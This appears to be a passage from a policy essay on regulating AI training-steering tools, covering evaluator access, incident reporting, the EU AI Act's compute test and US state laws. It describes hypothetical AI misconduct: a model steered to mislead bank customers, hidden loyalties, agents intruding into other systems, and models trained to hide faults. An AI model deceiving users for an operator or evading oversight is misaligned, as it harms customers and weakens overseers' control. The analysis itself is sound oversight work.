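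The other three assessors might not catch it either. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which may be unrelated to the bank's model. Goodfire could well see the relevant features change, but its findings go primarily to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce may have the best chance, since it will assess the coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after a model's main training and could point out that none of them checks whether a model lies to users on an operator's behalf. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices, which was one of the main jobs Amodei had in mind.

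METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. This is another check that would suit intentional design well, because a steering tool could accidentally remove the visible signs of a fault and leave the fault in place.

Even full access may produce more material than people can read. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's team had only six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Suppose a log holds 10,000 interventions, five of them harmful, and an evaluator reads 200 at random. The chance of seeing at least one harmful entry is just under 10% (about 1 − 0.98⁵). Searching the log for words like "deference" would improve the odds if the labels were accurate.

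Such differences in access could be easier to compare using the four levels of assurance defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which range from a time-limited system audit to continuous checking that could withstand deception by the company. OpenAI's pilots, which last weeks or months and cover selected questions, look much closer to the bottom of that scale.

### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators also need to be free to report unfavorable findings. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September saying that frontier companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds.

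Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI raise similar doubts.

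METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If several companies paid into an independently run fund, that would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator would still depend on the company for access.

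Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, Reuters reported in October. This risk gives even an honest company a reason to limit what evaluators see. Giving evaluators access also doesn't make their tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

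### Incident reports and staff who speak up

Suppose the bank's new assistant passes every check and goes into use. Some customers pay too much for their accounts, and a few later discover that the assistant misled them. An incident-reporting system would collect their complaints, pass them to the developer and tell other developers what went wrong.

Aviation has a long-established model for this. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. The system therefore gets reports of near misses and unsafe conditions that might otherwise stay hidden. (It doesn't cover accidents, which other authorities investigate.)

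AI companies have less reason to be candid, because an honest list of incidents can become evidence against the company that wrote it. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Reporting also works badly for this fault. The bank would normally complain through its account manager at the developer, but it is pleased with the new model. Most of the people who lost money don't know there was a cheaper account.

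An employee might notice a problem sooner. A published whistleblowing policy tells staff where to report it, but they also have to believe they can do so safely. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Even if the employees did violate the rules, dismissals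 like these can make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

The new assessment programme gives them another reason for caution. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer worried about the bank's request would therefore have to reveal themselves to OpenAI to tell Apollo about it, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A good intervention log would help a lot, because Apollo could check the engineer's account against it.

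Steering tools could weaken whistleblowing as a safeguard by reducing the number of people involved in a change. If 30 people know about an improper change and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If an AI agent does most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14%. These figures are only a rough guide because real colleagues influence one another. Whistleblower laws may make people more willing to report a change they know about, but they don't increase the number who know.

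### How far does the genetic engineering comparison hold?

McGrath compares the step from ordinary training to intentional design with the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. He expects some fears about the technology to prove unfounded and others to be good reasons to avoid certain directions.

The history of genetic engineering partly supports him. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence accumulated and many of the feared hazards didn't appear.

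A developer could adapt the Asilomar meeting's approach by allowing intentional design on small models first and requiring more evidence before anyone used it on frontier models. But containment worked in biology partly because researchers could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and nobody knows how to make a capable model that stops working when someone copies its weights. The meeting also focused on accidents and largely set aside deliberate misuse and wider ethical questions, while some of the most serious worries about intentional design concern what people would do with it on purpose.

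The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding, since it paid for much of the research. Its rules didn't bind private companies that took no NIH funds, though many followed them voluntarily. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable power over how they train their models.

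## Which laws already apply, and whom do they miss?

Legislatures can bind private companies that take no public money, and several have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. Whether their laws cover a company depends on its role: a frontier developer steering its own model, a customer modifying someone else's, or a vendor that only supplies the tool.

### Developers under the EU's AI Act

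Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on "providers", its term for companies anywhere in the world that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

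As a rough test, the Commission regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

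These duties still apply when a developer steers its model. Everything the developer does to the model after starting the main pretraining run, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of that model's lifecycle. So when the developer in the earlier example makes its model more deferential to the bank, it must update the documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing it.

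The documentation must cover the training process, which ought to include a step that changed what the model learned. But the developer only has to show it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. The public sees the summary of training content, but readers can learn little from it about a steered model because they can no longer tell from the data what the model learned.

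The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a hidden loyalty in a widely used model might well qualify. However, the definition also ties the risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a developer could argue that a loyalty isn't a capability. A lie about a cheaper bank account almost certainly wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

The Act is less clear about models that a company keeps to itself. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal work that is essential to a service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build its successor may not meet either condition, even though it could pass on a hidden loyalty. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts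 think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so the largest developers could be fined hundreds of millions of euros.

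So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If the Commission can miss agents breaking into other companies' systems, it could easily miss a change in a model's values that causes no incident.

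### Developers under American state law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the states moving ahead without one at the start of December. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers. In California and New York, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Illinois modelled its law on California's. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

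All three laws require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026).

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), with penalties of up to $3 million per violation (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). A $3 million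 penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in over $500 million a year.

These laws are about catastrophes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the risks California's law covers: 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. Neither the bank's dishonest assistant nor a chatbot with a political slant is close to any of these. A hidden loyalty could fall under the last one, since a model that secretly serves someone else has in a sense evaded its user's control. But the developer writes its own framework and could easily leave this possibility out.

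Illinois comes closest to regulating changes to a model's values. Its law requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This should make it harder for an employee to secretly add a loyalty to a model, but it does much less to stop an executive who can authorise the change. The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it could argue that a small change to the model's manner isn't substantial.

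Only Illinois requires audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor may have little to examine if the framework doesn't mention how the company steers training. Illinois also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on those reports. California protects whistleblowers too, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

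Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent organisations that assess AI models. The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes the system as voluntary. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The laws will make it easier for developers that want an outside check to choose a qualified assessor, but neither is a substitute for Illinois's compulsory audit.

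Federal politicians may still override some state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, though she had not yet released the full text. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still move faster.

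### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

The signatories agreed that each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions the "alignment" of models as well as their capabilities, so it comes closer to covering intentional design than the state laws do. But the subjects it names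 are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems, and it doesn't mention hidden loyalties or political influence.

The agreement also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could count a week of interviews as an independent assessment, another could give its evaluator months of access to training records, and both could claim to have kept the agreement. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

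### Customers and the one-third test

Now suppose that, instead of asking a developer, the bank downloads an open-weight model, steers it with a tool like Silico, and releases the result in Europe. The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider in their own right. The European Commission decided that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

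If a customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A customer who exceeds the threshold must document the modification and publish a summary of the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer must also evaluate the new model and manage its risks.

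The Commission estimates training compute for many language models as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* the number of tokens in training. If a customer trains the same model on *D*′ further tokens, the ratio that the test depends on is

6*PD*′ / 6*PD* = *D*′ / *D*

A customer becomes a provider by training the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used, regardless of the model's size or what it learns from the training.

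Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modification would have to use more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations to cross the threshold. If the customer steered the model with a dataset the size of Dolci, which has about 260,000 preference pairs, and each pair contained 2,000 tokens, the dataset would total 520 million tokens. Training on it would take about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0026% of the original training. The threshold is about 13,000 times higher, so the customer would need more than three billion such pairs to reach it.

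Yet training on Dolci's 260,000 pairs was enough to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

The computing power that steering adds makes little difference to this calculation. Even if steering made each token take a hundred times as much computing power to process, the customer would use less than 1% of the threshold. Much of the extra computing power might not count, because the Commission excludes what goes into training auxiliary models, such as reward models, and into purely diagnostic tests. Probes and feature dictionaries arguably belong in one of those categories. If steering tools come to achieve the same change with less training, their users will fall even further below the threshold.

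The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure and that few modifications may currently meet its test. It chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it expects the test to matter more as people use more compute to modify models. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing a powerful model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the specific test and explains that most fine-tuning falls outside it, and a customer could reasonably rely on that explanation.

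American state laws don't close this gap. They count the compute from later fine-tuning and other material modifications together with the original run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But the duties fall on whoever trained the frontier model, and a customer who contributes a tiny fraction of the compute probably didn't train it. The invented model also uses only about an eighth of the 10²⁶ operations needed to reach the threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis gives that threshold as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 100,000 times what the bank would use.

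### Rules that depend on use

Some European rules apply to customers however little computing power they use, because the rules concern what an AI system does. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An assistant that persuaded vulnerable people to give up their savings might break the ban, but one that hid a slightly cheaper account probably wouldn't.

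Lawmakers can extend this approach. Another ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, regardless of how much computing power went into them.

The bank would also face stricter rules if it used its model to decide who is creditworthy, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who makes a system high-risk by modifying it may become its provider. This summer, the EU postponed the resulting duties to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

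Rules about how a model is used suit steering better than rules based on compute thresholds, because a small change in training can greatly change a model's behaviour. But rules about use depend on someone noticing that behaviour. The victim of a fake nude image can show it to the police, whereas a person whose assistant subtly favours a politician may never suspect anything.

### Vendors of steering tools

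None of these laws has a category for a company that only supplies a training-steering tool. The European Commission treats a company that releases a model under its own name as the provider, even if it had another company develop the model. So when Goodfire's researchers steer a model under contract, the duties stay with the customer. The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models. The White House accord's signatories include a supplier, Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, but not Goodfire.

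Two rules do cover vendors to a limited extent. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. This duty also starts in December 2027. In California, AB 1405's standards might apply to Goodfire's work inside OpenAI if that work counts as auditing. The standards would then regulate Goodfire as an assessor, but they would not limit what its customers do with Silico.

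### Should the law cover vendors?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that people who modify a model can make it more capable or damage its safety features, and so defeat rules that apply only to its original developer. It also recognises that rules imposed directly on so many different modifiers could be hard to enforce and could hold back innovation. Only a few companies sell steering tools to these modifiers, so a duty on vendors would reach many modifiers at once, through companies that can already see what customers are trying to do.

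Such a law could require a vendor to check who its customers are before they steer a highly capable model, keep records of attempts to change a model's refusals, honesty or obedience, and report suspected plans to cause serious harm. Silico's terms let Goodfire reveal a customer's confidential project to comply with the law but not just to prevent harm, so a reporting duty would allow it to disclose such plans.

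Opponents of regulating steering tools can first point out that nobody has measured how much risk the tools add. For a small open-weight model, they probably add very little. The rules would not cover ordinary fine-tuning, so a customer who wanted to remove a model's refusals could switch to a fine-tuning service or rent some processors. The paperwork would then fall mostly on customers who had nothing to hide.

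A vendor that reported every attempt to make a model deceptive would soon report safety researchers, because their work can look like misuse. Lamerton and Roger had to train secretly loyal models before they could test auditors on them, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to train models to hide their faults.

The definition would also be difficult to write. Software that lets someone inspect a model's internals and change its training includes free code that academics share. A law that covered this code would burden people without compliance departments, but exempting it would leave a determined misuser with a free alternative. The rules might also strengthen Goodfire's position in the market, because it could handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor could.

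On present evidence, a law aimed only at steering tools would be hard to justify. A better rule would cover any commercial service that lets customers change the weights of a highly capable model, whether through steering or ordinary fine-tuning. Whether the rule applied to a project would depend on tests of what the model can do, so a small but dangerous biology model would still be covered. Registered researchers could get approval for a whole programme of work instead of for each experiment. The rule still wouldn't cover groups that run open models on their own hardware.

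Frontier developers need less new law because Europe already requires them to document their training, and California requires them to publish risk frameworks. New York will require frameworks from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. Regulators could ask for a record of steering interventions in the European documentation, and state legislatures could require the same record in the frameworks. Illinois's auditors could then start checking those records in 2028.
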